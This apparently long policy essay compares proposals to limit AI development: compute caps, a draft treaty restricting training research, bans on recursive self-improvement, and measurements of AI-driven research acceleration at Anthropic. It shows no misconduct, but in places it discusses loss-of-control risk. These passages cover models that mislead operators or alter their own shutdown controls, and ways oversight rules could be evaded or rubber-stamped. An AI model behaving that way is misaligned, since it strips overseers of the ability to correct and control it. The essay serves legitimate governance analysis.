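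Aguirre's cap is higher partly because he intends it only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He calls it "a somewhat blunt tool" that would not stop dangerous human-level systems unless governments set it quite low. For those systems he relies on licences and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Scher and colleagues want the cap itself to stop AI from reaching human level, so it has to be much lower.

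*Keep the Future Human* also proposes a limit on how fast a system may run after training, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s working on one system by Aguirre's rough conversion. Unlike a training cap, this limit might constrain a company that connects thousands of copies of a legal model with scaffolding. The MIRI draft has no equivalent, though it accepts that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe in use already existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

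Aguirre also counts computation more inclusively. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it was distilled from, and a fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the original. A developer who distilled a very large model into a small one could therefore exceed the cap even if the final run was tiny. Discarded failed trials do not count.

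A higher cap makes hidden violations easier to find, because a site with 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the cap is lowered. But a government that adopts a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP has to be confident that nobody can build a superintelligence with a tenth or a hundredth as much compute.

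### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most compute thresholds now in law impose duties on developers rather than prohibit training. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Under both laws, a developer that meets these duties may train a model ten times larger the following year.

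| Proposal or law | Training banned above | Lower threshold | What the lower threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Nothing |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | A licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Reports to a regulator |
| EU AI Act | No ban | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
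| California SB 53 | No ban | 10²⁶ FLOP | Published safety plans and incident reports |

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover. A model's size brings it to the Commission's attention, but the Commission cannot fine a developer for size alone.

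*New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a treaty proposal that is stricter than a reporting duty but looser than a cap. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, along with the security and management of the companies developing them, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

Mistakes are much less serious under a reporting threshold than under a cap. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to fill in forms and run some tests, but under a cap the developer couldn't build the same model without an exemption. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends reporting thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that may need further scrutiny.

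Reporting thresholds and caps on training computation go out of date in opposite directions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation that leading developers use for training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed reporting threshold catches more models each year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, which dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. A cap, by contrast, has to be lowered over time because better methods let developers do more with the same computation.

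Existing laws depend heavily on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to check the compute totals that developers declare. A regulator can tolerate this when reporting truthfully only means more paperwork for the developer. But a company planning a banned run would have a strong reason to lie, so the MIRI draft needs inspectors and registered chips.

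### Setting a limit without knowing the danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but since nobody can confidently predict that before training, they use computation as "an available proxy". Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. How well computation indicates capability is disputed. Extra computation during use can also raise a model's performance, although Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that training computation still limits the gains.

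MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Developers forecast how well a larger model will predict text using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. These formulas assume fixed methods and data, and nobody has a reliable way to use their results to predict whether a model could run AI research or defeat a government. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and would rather brake early.

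The limit on training compute can't be lowered indefinitely for the sake of caution. A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day. The commenter argued that a limit that low would be impractical to enforce, and that any plan should avoid depending on it.

Better algorithms could make a limit on training hard to enforce, even if MIRI's first guess at the limit is right. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. After four years at the threefold rate, developers could use 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to do what takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen H100s could finish that training in nine days instead of two years, and the treaty would leave those chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues therefore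 argue that a limit on training can last only if governments also restrict research into better training methods.

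## Restricting research on methods as well as training

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway because they think stopping superintelligence would require it.

ControlAI illustrates the savings from better methods with an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. He estimates that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to develop, while an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train. Some of that drop came from faster and cheaper chips, but a cap on the size of training runs would not have prevented the part that came from better methods.

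### Steady progress, jumps and new approaches

At the threefold yearly rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the smallest group of chips that inspectors need to watch shrinks to a third of its size each year. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and to a fifth of an H100 after four. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then inspectors would have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

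Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of ordinary progress. If methods improved steadily, officials would see their limits becoming unsafe and could lower them in time, but a jump might give them almost no warning. Scher and colleagues warn that a method that used fine-tuning or inference computation much more efficiently would put the treaty and its verification at serious risk.

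The third worry is that someone finds an alternative to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, that needs far fewer chips. A treaty enforced by counting chips would do little to restrict it. Scher and colleagues offer less evidence for this worry than for the other two. They point out that people learn from much less data than current models do. This suggests that more efficient methods exist, but it isn't evidence that anyone is close to finding one.

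There is better evidence that useful research can require little computing power. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the computation at which the treaty would begin to monitor a training run.

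Scher also reports evidence on the other side. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones, and several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. A researcher who needs large experiments to tell good ideas from bad would run into the training limits, which would slow the research even without a ban. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips holds research back. If the research needs many chips, the rules on chips already restrain it and a separate ban is less necessary. If it needs few, governments have more reason to ban it but less chance of finding it.

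### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", the draft's abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, or that would undermine verification. It lists four kinds of restricted research:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop it
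- decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the training limits
- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Decentralised training spreads one run across machines in different places. It would help a group trying to stay below the sixteen-chip limit at each site, but hospitals also use it to train a shared model without sending one another their patients' records. Officials would have to decide whether an improvement to the hospitals' method would also help the first group.

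The two chip categories protect the treaty's inspection system. More efficient chips need less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find, and a new way of making chips could create a supply that nobody tracks. Neither category has a qualifier such as "significantly", and factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops, often with the same equipment, so an advance meant for phones could fall under the rule. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". That seems optimistic for a rule on chip fabrication, since they estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, although perhaps only a few thousand of them are crucial researchers.

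The Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body would class all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review, and they would have to prevent banned research. The article gives no criteria for sorting projects into the two classes, although the class would determine whether a project could go ahead. Each country would set its own penalties, which Scher thinks could plausibly include prison.

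Governments would also have to stop anyone from helping with banned research. The article lists funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues included this list to prevent people from evading the ban by dividing a project among countries. For example, a company in one country might hire a researcher in a second, who operates chips in a third. The list also covers much ordinary academic work, including supervising a thesis and publishing it in a journal.

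Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks.

Every member country would send a representative to the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions as circumstances changed. If waiting posed a security risk, the technical body's director-general could move the boundary immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, approved it by consensus.

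### The list of approved techniques

The draft would also limit developers to approved AI methods for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body would keep the list of these methods, called the AI Technique Whitelist.

With a list of permitted methods, inspectors only have to check whether a method is on the list, not judge whether it is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would treat an unlisted method as evidence of restricted research, though an honest developer might equally have borrowed a harmless technique from another field. The draft doesn't set out how a developer could get a method added to the list, how long that would take, or what standard the method would have to meet.

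The list restricts the use of new methods in monitored runs but does little to prevent their discovery, because it doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP. Suppose a team working below that threshold finds a method that needs a hundred times less computation. Using it in a monitored run would expose the team, but it could train a model just under 10²² FLOP that matches what would otherwise take 10²⁴, and no inspector would look at the code. The list therefore works best against modest improvements, and the ban on research is needed to prevent large ones.

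### An earlier and stricter draft

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its website has an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which restricts much more research.

| Subject | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | Significant gains towards superintelligence, or dramatic savings in computation |
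| Decentralised training | All such methods, plus any optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence development outside monitored sites, or that target the training limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Chip fabrication and design | Restricted | Restricted |
| Research on specific applications | No protection in Article VIII | Permitted and encouraged |
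| Methods in monitored training runs | No approved list | Approved list only |
| Lasting changes to the boundary | Majority vote of a 15-member council | Consensus of the United States and China |

Under the earlier wording, a student who wrote a better timetabling program using hand-coded logical rules could be doing restricted research, because the program might count as AI and doesn't use machine learning, in which a system learns from data. Officials could class the work as controlled rather than banned, but they would still have to monitor it. The later draft would not restrict the student's work.

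The narrower wording is less clear. "Any improvement" is a harsh rule, but most researchers could apply it to their own work. "Significantly" and "dramatically" allow a lot of harmless research, but leave researchers to guess where the rule begins. The narrower text also refers to Article III for the procedure by which officials can change the categories in Article VIII, yet Article III's list of articles open to such changes omits Article VIII. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft includes it, so the omission is probably a mistake.

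### Five projects under Article VIII

Suppose a graduate student finds a better optimiser, the part of a training program that sets how far to adjust each parameter after an error, and it produces the same model with 20% less computation. The article restricts only dramatic reductions, and the student could reasonably argue that 20% isn't dramatic. But five such reductions in a row would cut the computation to about a third, which is a full year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. In their notes, they call for a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", but the article, read literally, would permit much of the slow progress that they give as a reason for having it. An optimiser that cut computation tenfold would be restricted, while officials would have to decide the student's case.

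The second project begins as safety work. A researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is looking for signs that a model deceives its users. She notices that large parts of the model contribute nothing during most of its training, so a developer could halve the cost of training by skipping them. Article VIII restricts research based on what it would do, so her purpose doesn't protect her. Under Article IX, each country would set up a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries, and she could use it if officials considered halving the cost dramatic. The article includes no guarantee that people who report will escape punishment, and it leaves unclear whether she could still publish what she learned about deception.

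A medical team might find that existing designs can't handle thirty years of a patient's records, and invent an architecture with a much longer memory. A medical purpose wouldn't be enough to protect this work, because protected research must also not advance general capabilities. Officials would have to judge whether the new architecture did. The technical body could grant the team an exception to train a larger model, but the draft doesn't exempt such runs from the list of approved techniques, so officials would also have to add the architecture to that list.

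The transformer shows how consequential that judgement could be. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, so an official reviewing the project might well have classed it as research on a specific application. But it turned out to be the jump in general capability that Scher and colleagues use to justify restricting research.

A mathematician might prove that a certain kind of learning needs only a hundredth of the data that current methods use. Article VIII isn't limited to experiments, so it could cover her proof even if she ran none and wrote no code. If the proof contains a usable method, it probably counts as an improvement in training. If it shows only that such a method must exist, it's unclear from the text whether it counts. If officials banned the work, her government would have to stop her from publishing it or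 teaching it to her students, and an American court might not allow that. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists the First Amendment among the litigation risks for a scheme that classifies AI research.

The last project is a safety method that also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a real example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method became a standard step in building chatbots.

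A new method with that effect would be an improvement in training general-purpose AI. It is harder to say whether it raised the model's capabilities "toward superintelligent performance", because a model can become more helpful without being able to solve harder problems. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Article IV allows exceptions for "safety evaluations", but these test a model and don't change how developers train it. So officials would have to decide this case too.

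### Safety research without an exemption

The missing exemption matters because Scher and colleagues want safety research to flourish during the halt. They suggest governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over many years. A rule that blocked the most useful alignment methods would therefore prolong the halt.

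A lot of safety research would remain legal. Researchers could study existing models and fine-tune them below the post-training limit, and much work on detecting deception or testing for dangerous abilities doesn't change training methods. The restrictions conflict most with safety research that changes how developers train models, because a model that understands instructions better and makes fewer mistakes is both safer in ordinary use and more capable.

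An exemption for safety research would create the opposite problem: every AI company could describe its reliability work as safety research, often truthfully, and the ban would stop very little. Drafters could instead presume that safety work is controlled rather than banned, which would let researchers continue under supervision. Scher lists two measures that would fit this approach: registering plans for controlled research in advance and reviewing results before publication. With advance registration, researchers would learn whether a project was allowed before spending years on it. But reviewers would still need a standard for refusing projects, and neither Article VIII nor the follow-up provides one.

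### Who draws the line

Scher and colleagues admit that banning broad categories of research is difficult when many people in the private sector already have the knowledge. They rely on officials to settle the boundary case by case, as a US agency does for nuclear secrets. Researchers could ask Research Controls whether a project is allowed, which is fairer than finding out when prosecuted. But the draft sets no deadline for a reply, though it gives a government suspected of cheating five days to explain itself.

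The MIRI Technical Governance Team hasn't yet specified which research to restrict. Scher leaves the question outside the scope of his follow-up, and no answer is apparent from the titles on the team's blog up to September 2026. The follow-up does suggest how enforcement could make the rule stricter. Scher imagines an automated reviewer reporting that "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research", where "restricted research" means banned work. Under Article VIII, a new algorithm would also have to bring a significant gain to qualify. But novelty is much easier for a machine or an inspector to detect, so in practice novelty alone might become the test.

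In an online discussion of the draft, a commenter suggested firmer rules, including a ban on any system that other researchers could successfully copy into a different field. That ban would have covered the transformer, but it would also cover a better way of handling missing data, which a hospital and a weather service could both use.

Vague categories give power to whoever interprets them. A director-general could ban a line of research overnight, though only for thirty days, and a government could use the rules to watch scientists it disliked. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control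 by several countries. Their draft mentions monitoring only the employment of certain researchers, and drops the intrusive provision for monitoring their whereabouts that appears in the earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is close and would concentrate power. Someone who doubts either claim would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. Officials could also be too lenient. The United States and China could each veto a lasting extension of the ban, and either might do so to protect a profitable line of research at home.

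Open science would suffer even if officials made good decisions quickly. Researchers now publish new training methods freely, and outsiders find errors and build on the results. Article VIII would end this for banned work and put controlled work under review. Scher and colleagues don't dispute this, and expect the restriction to be "somewhat broad within AI".

This drawback would be hard to avoid, because a ban has to discourage most of the field to slow progress much. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion to effort. If it did, Scher's figures imply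 that a reduction in computing needs that now takes one year to achieve would take between 10 and 100 years.

Those estimates depend on human researchers being afraid of breaking the law. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people. But the threat of prison doesn't deter AI systems, and anyone with a copy of one can make more.

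## Banning AI that improves AI

Governments could restrict only the research that AI systems do, which would avoid policing what people study. Several proposals would do this by forbidding recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's systems can't yet develop their successors unaided, but could sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

The main argument for drawing the line here is speed. Progress now depends partly on how many researchers a company employs and how fast they work. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend on the supply of computation and any gains in efficiency. A regulator that needed a year to write a rule might then be several generations of models behind when it finished. Faults might also build up if a model that occasionally misled its operators designed the next one, and people could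 understand each generation less well than the last until they lost control.

Most other research could continue. A student who designed a better optimiser or a mathematician who proved a theorem about learning would not need permission, as long as people rather than AI systems did the work.

Researchers disagree about whether automating research would cause a runaway. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three links: better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even though experiments still need chips, and that research has to produce better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the process, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

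A ban on self-improvement would also leave human researchers free to reach superintelligence at their own pace. Supporters who think superintelligence is dangerous however people build it would still need one of the other limits.

### From the Beijing red lines to a "skinny bill"

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing listing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The same limit applied to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, signed the statement. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published that October, set out a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, which included prohibiting AIs from improving other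 AIs.

Casar took up the idea in November 2026, when he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress. According to Reason, he then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he pointed to as a guide, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Its precursor trait about automating AI research concerns what a system can do, whereas a skinny bill might forbid companies from using a system to automate that research.

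Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has a broader plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in September. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

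The agency would also license the training and deployment of leading models, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to it. Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or logging, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. A prosecutor could prove these acts fairly easily. "Knowingly" is also a fairer standard than the recklessness standard in the Sanders and Casar bill.

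Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Khanna's summary covers the last two. The trigger depends on what "recursively self-improve" means, which Stan's account doesn't define.

A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require only monitoring. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to track how far AI systems autonomously develop later models. The office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including several chief executives, asked for help building the tools to pace automated AI development.

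### Systems that change their own parameters

In the most literal sense, a self-improving system is one that changes its own parameters. An inspector could test for this by checking whether any process writes to the parameter files while the model is running.

But at AI companies, a model usually writes training code for a run that produces a new model, and the old model's parameters stay the same. Under this definition, a company could let its agents design, launch and supervise the training of a successor without breaking the law. It could also let them rewrite their own scaffolding, since that changes no parameters.

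The definition would also cover a spam filter that adjusts itself every night to the day's messages. It might cover AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that became better than any human at chess by learning from games against itself.

Khanna's clause on objectives and shutdown controls is better targeted, because few legitimate products need to change their own shutdown controls. But as Stan reports the clause, a model could comply with it and still train a successor that has no shutdown controls. Drafters could close this gap by also covering new systems, as the Beijing statement does. They would then have to decide whether the clause covers distillation.

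### AI doing more than a set share of the work

A law could instead cap the share of research that AI does, perhaps at half. By one measure, Anthropic has already passed that point. As of May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code.

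A laboratory that had to reduce its share of AI-written code could begin by changing what it counted. Anthropic's 80% figure leaves out code that other software generates automatically. If such code were counted, a company that produced more of it would appear to rely less on AI. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours.

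People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If those two human tasks took eight hours, a company could report AI's share of the project as 99%, measured by time, or as zero, measured by who chose the problem and how to score it.

A cap would constrain speed if officials could measure the share in the hours that people would have needed. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit the whole. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and finishes it instantly, the whole job goes at most this many times faster:

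1 / (1 − *p*)

AI can make research at most five times faster if it does 80% of the work, ten times faster at 90% and a hundred times faster at 99%. A laboratory just inside a 90% cap could work at almost ten times its old speed, so the cap would not amount to a pause. The laboratory could also hire more people, and each extra hour of human work would allow nine more hours of AI work.

Nobody observes the hours that people would have needed, either. Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in April, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have taken four years. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so it is unclear whether an inspector should add those four years to AI's share.

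### A measured speed-up

Limiting the acceleration itself would more directly address what people fear, and Anthropic already has a voluntary version of such a limit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

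The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

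The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in AECI | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
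| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

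Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but it means outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026) disputes that figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers get more help from AI has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, and that counting those chips cuts AI's share to less than half.

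A legal limit of two would have been very hard to apply to these results. The confidence interval for AECI includes values above and below two, so neither a prosecutor nor the company could have proved whether the company had exceeded the limit. The evidence also arrives late. METR estimates that in the year before the assessment appeared, Anthropic had already made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its former rate.

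The choice of data could determine whether a company is found to have exceeded a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company facing a limit of 1.8 would have a good reason to leave those models out. It could also choose a faster period as its baseline or attribute the growth to new staff. A company founded last year would have no earlier period to use as a baseline.

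Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research show how much can depend on rounding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

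Surveys of staff wouldn't settle the matter. In March, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this could mean several things. One is that the help is worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which Redwood thinks is very unlikely. METR (2026) had earlier criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing.

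Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer register improvements. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Drafters would also have to specify which speedup they are limiting. Cotra estimates that for better methods alone to double the overall rate of progress, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as labour, so if both inputs matter equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing labour to no more than double would therefore be a far stricter limit than allowing the rate of progress to no more than double.

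Even a perfectly measured limit would mostly delay superintelligence. A laboratory that worked at 1.9 times the old rate for three years would legally make 5.7 years' worth of progress.

### Improvement without human approval

A rule based on approval would avoid most of this measurement. A named person would have to agree before an AI system changed a model, started a training run or altered its own controls. Companies could keep signed records, and an auditor could compare them with logs of the agents' actions. The Beijing statement and Khanna's bill use versions of this idea.

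The easiest way to comply with such a rule is to approve everything. If a laboratory's agents propose 2,000 changes a day and one engineer has eight hours to review them, she has about fourteen seconds for each. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, and it now uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes for defects. The company found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But an engineer who approves whatever the automated reviewer passes adds little to the review.

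A laboratory could also define "step" broadly. If each new model counted as one step, a single approval could cover months of work in which agents chose the data, ran the experiments and rewrote the training code. Counting each experiment as a step would slow ordinary research that no one considers dangerous. Drafters could instead require approval for the few decisions that matter most, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model access to the company's systems, and require the approver to write down what she checked.

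The Beijing wording is stricter than a rule requiring only human approval, because it also calls for human "assistance" and covers what a system is able to do. A laboratory whose model could build its successor unaided would break that red line even if its staff helped with the work, so officials would again have to test capabilities.

Human judgement still contributes something. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model, Mythos Preview, 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A rule requiring people to choose the research direction would keep that judgement in the process for now. But Anthropic expects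 the acceleration to compound even if Claude never becomes good at choosing directions, because most AI progress is incremental and Claude already does incremental work well.

### When AI already writes most of the code

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research. That definition is sensible for a study, but a ban with the same scope would be extremely broad. Engineers at the leading laboratories would have to write most of their code by hand. The student with the optimiser would break the law by asking a chatbot to find a bug. The ban would also hamper safety research, including the experiment on weak supervisors and the automated search for security flaws.

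At the other extreme, a law could forbid only the complete loop, in which AI designs and builds its successor without human involvement. By Anthropic's account, the company wouldn't have to change anything it does today. The acceleration that METR measured would be legal, and people could gradually hand AI every decision but one.

One possible compromise is to freeze the automation of AI research at its present level. The law would then need a way to measure that level, and the available measures give different results. A freeze would also favour whichever company had automated most before the law took effect.

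Khanna's approach is more workable because an agency could approve particular uses. The agency might let AI agents fix bugs and test code freely, but require a licence before they designed or launched a training run above a certain size. Auditors inside the laboratory could examine the work itself instead of relying on a percentage. The agency would still need a rule for smaller companies and universities, since the summary names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and anyone else can rent a coding agent and have it work on training methods.

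Tadepalli's analysis supports limiting the computation that companies use for research instead. In his formula, the rate of progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by four and research computation stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research computation, progress is four times as fast. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a person or an AI had an idea, but a limit on research computation would also slow experiments by people.

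## Leaving research free and regulating release and use

Limits on capabilities, training runs, research methods and automated research stop some work before anyone knows whether it would hurt people. Opponents of prohibition would leave that work unregulated and apply the law when a company releases a model or somebody uses it.

### The case against an earlier line

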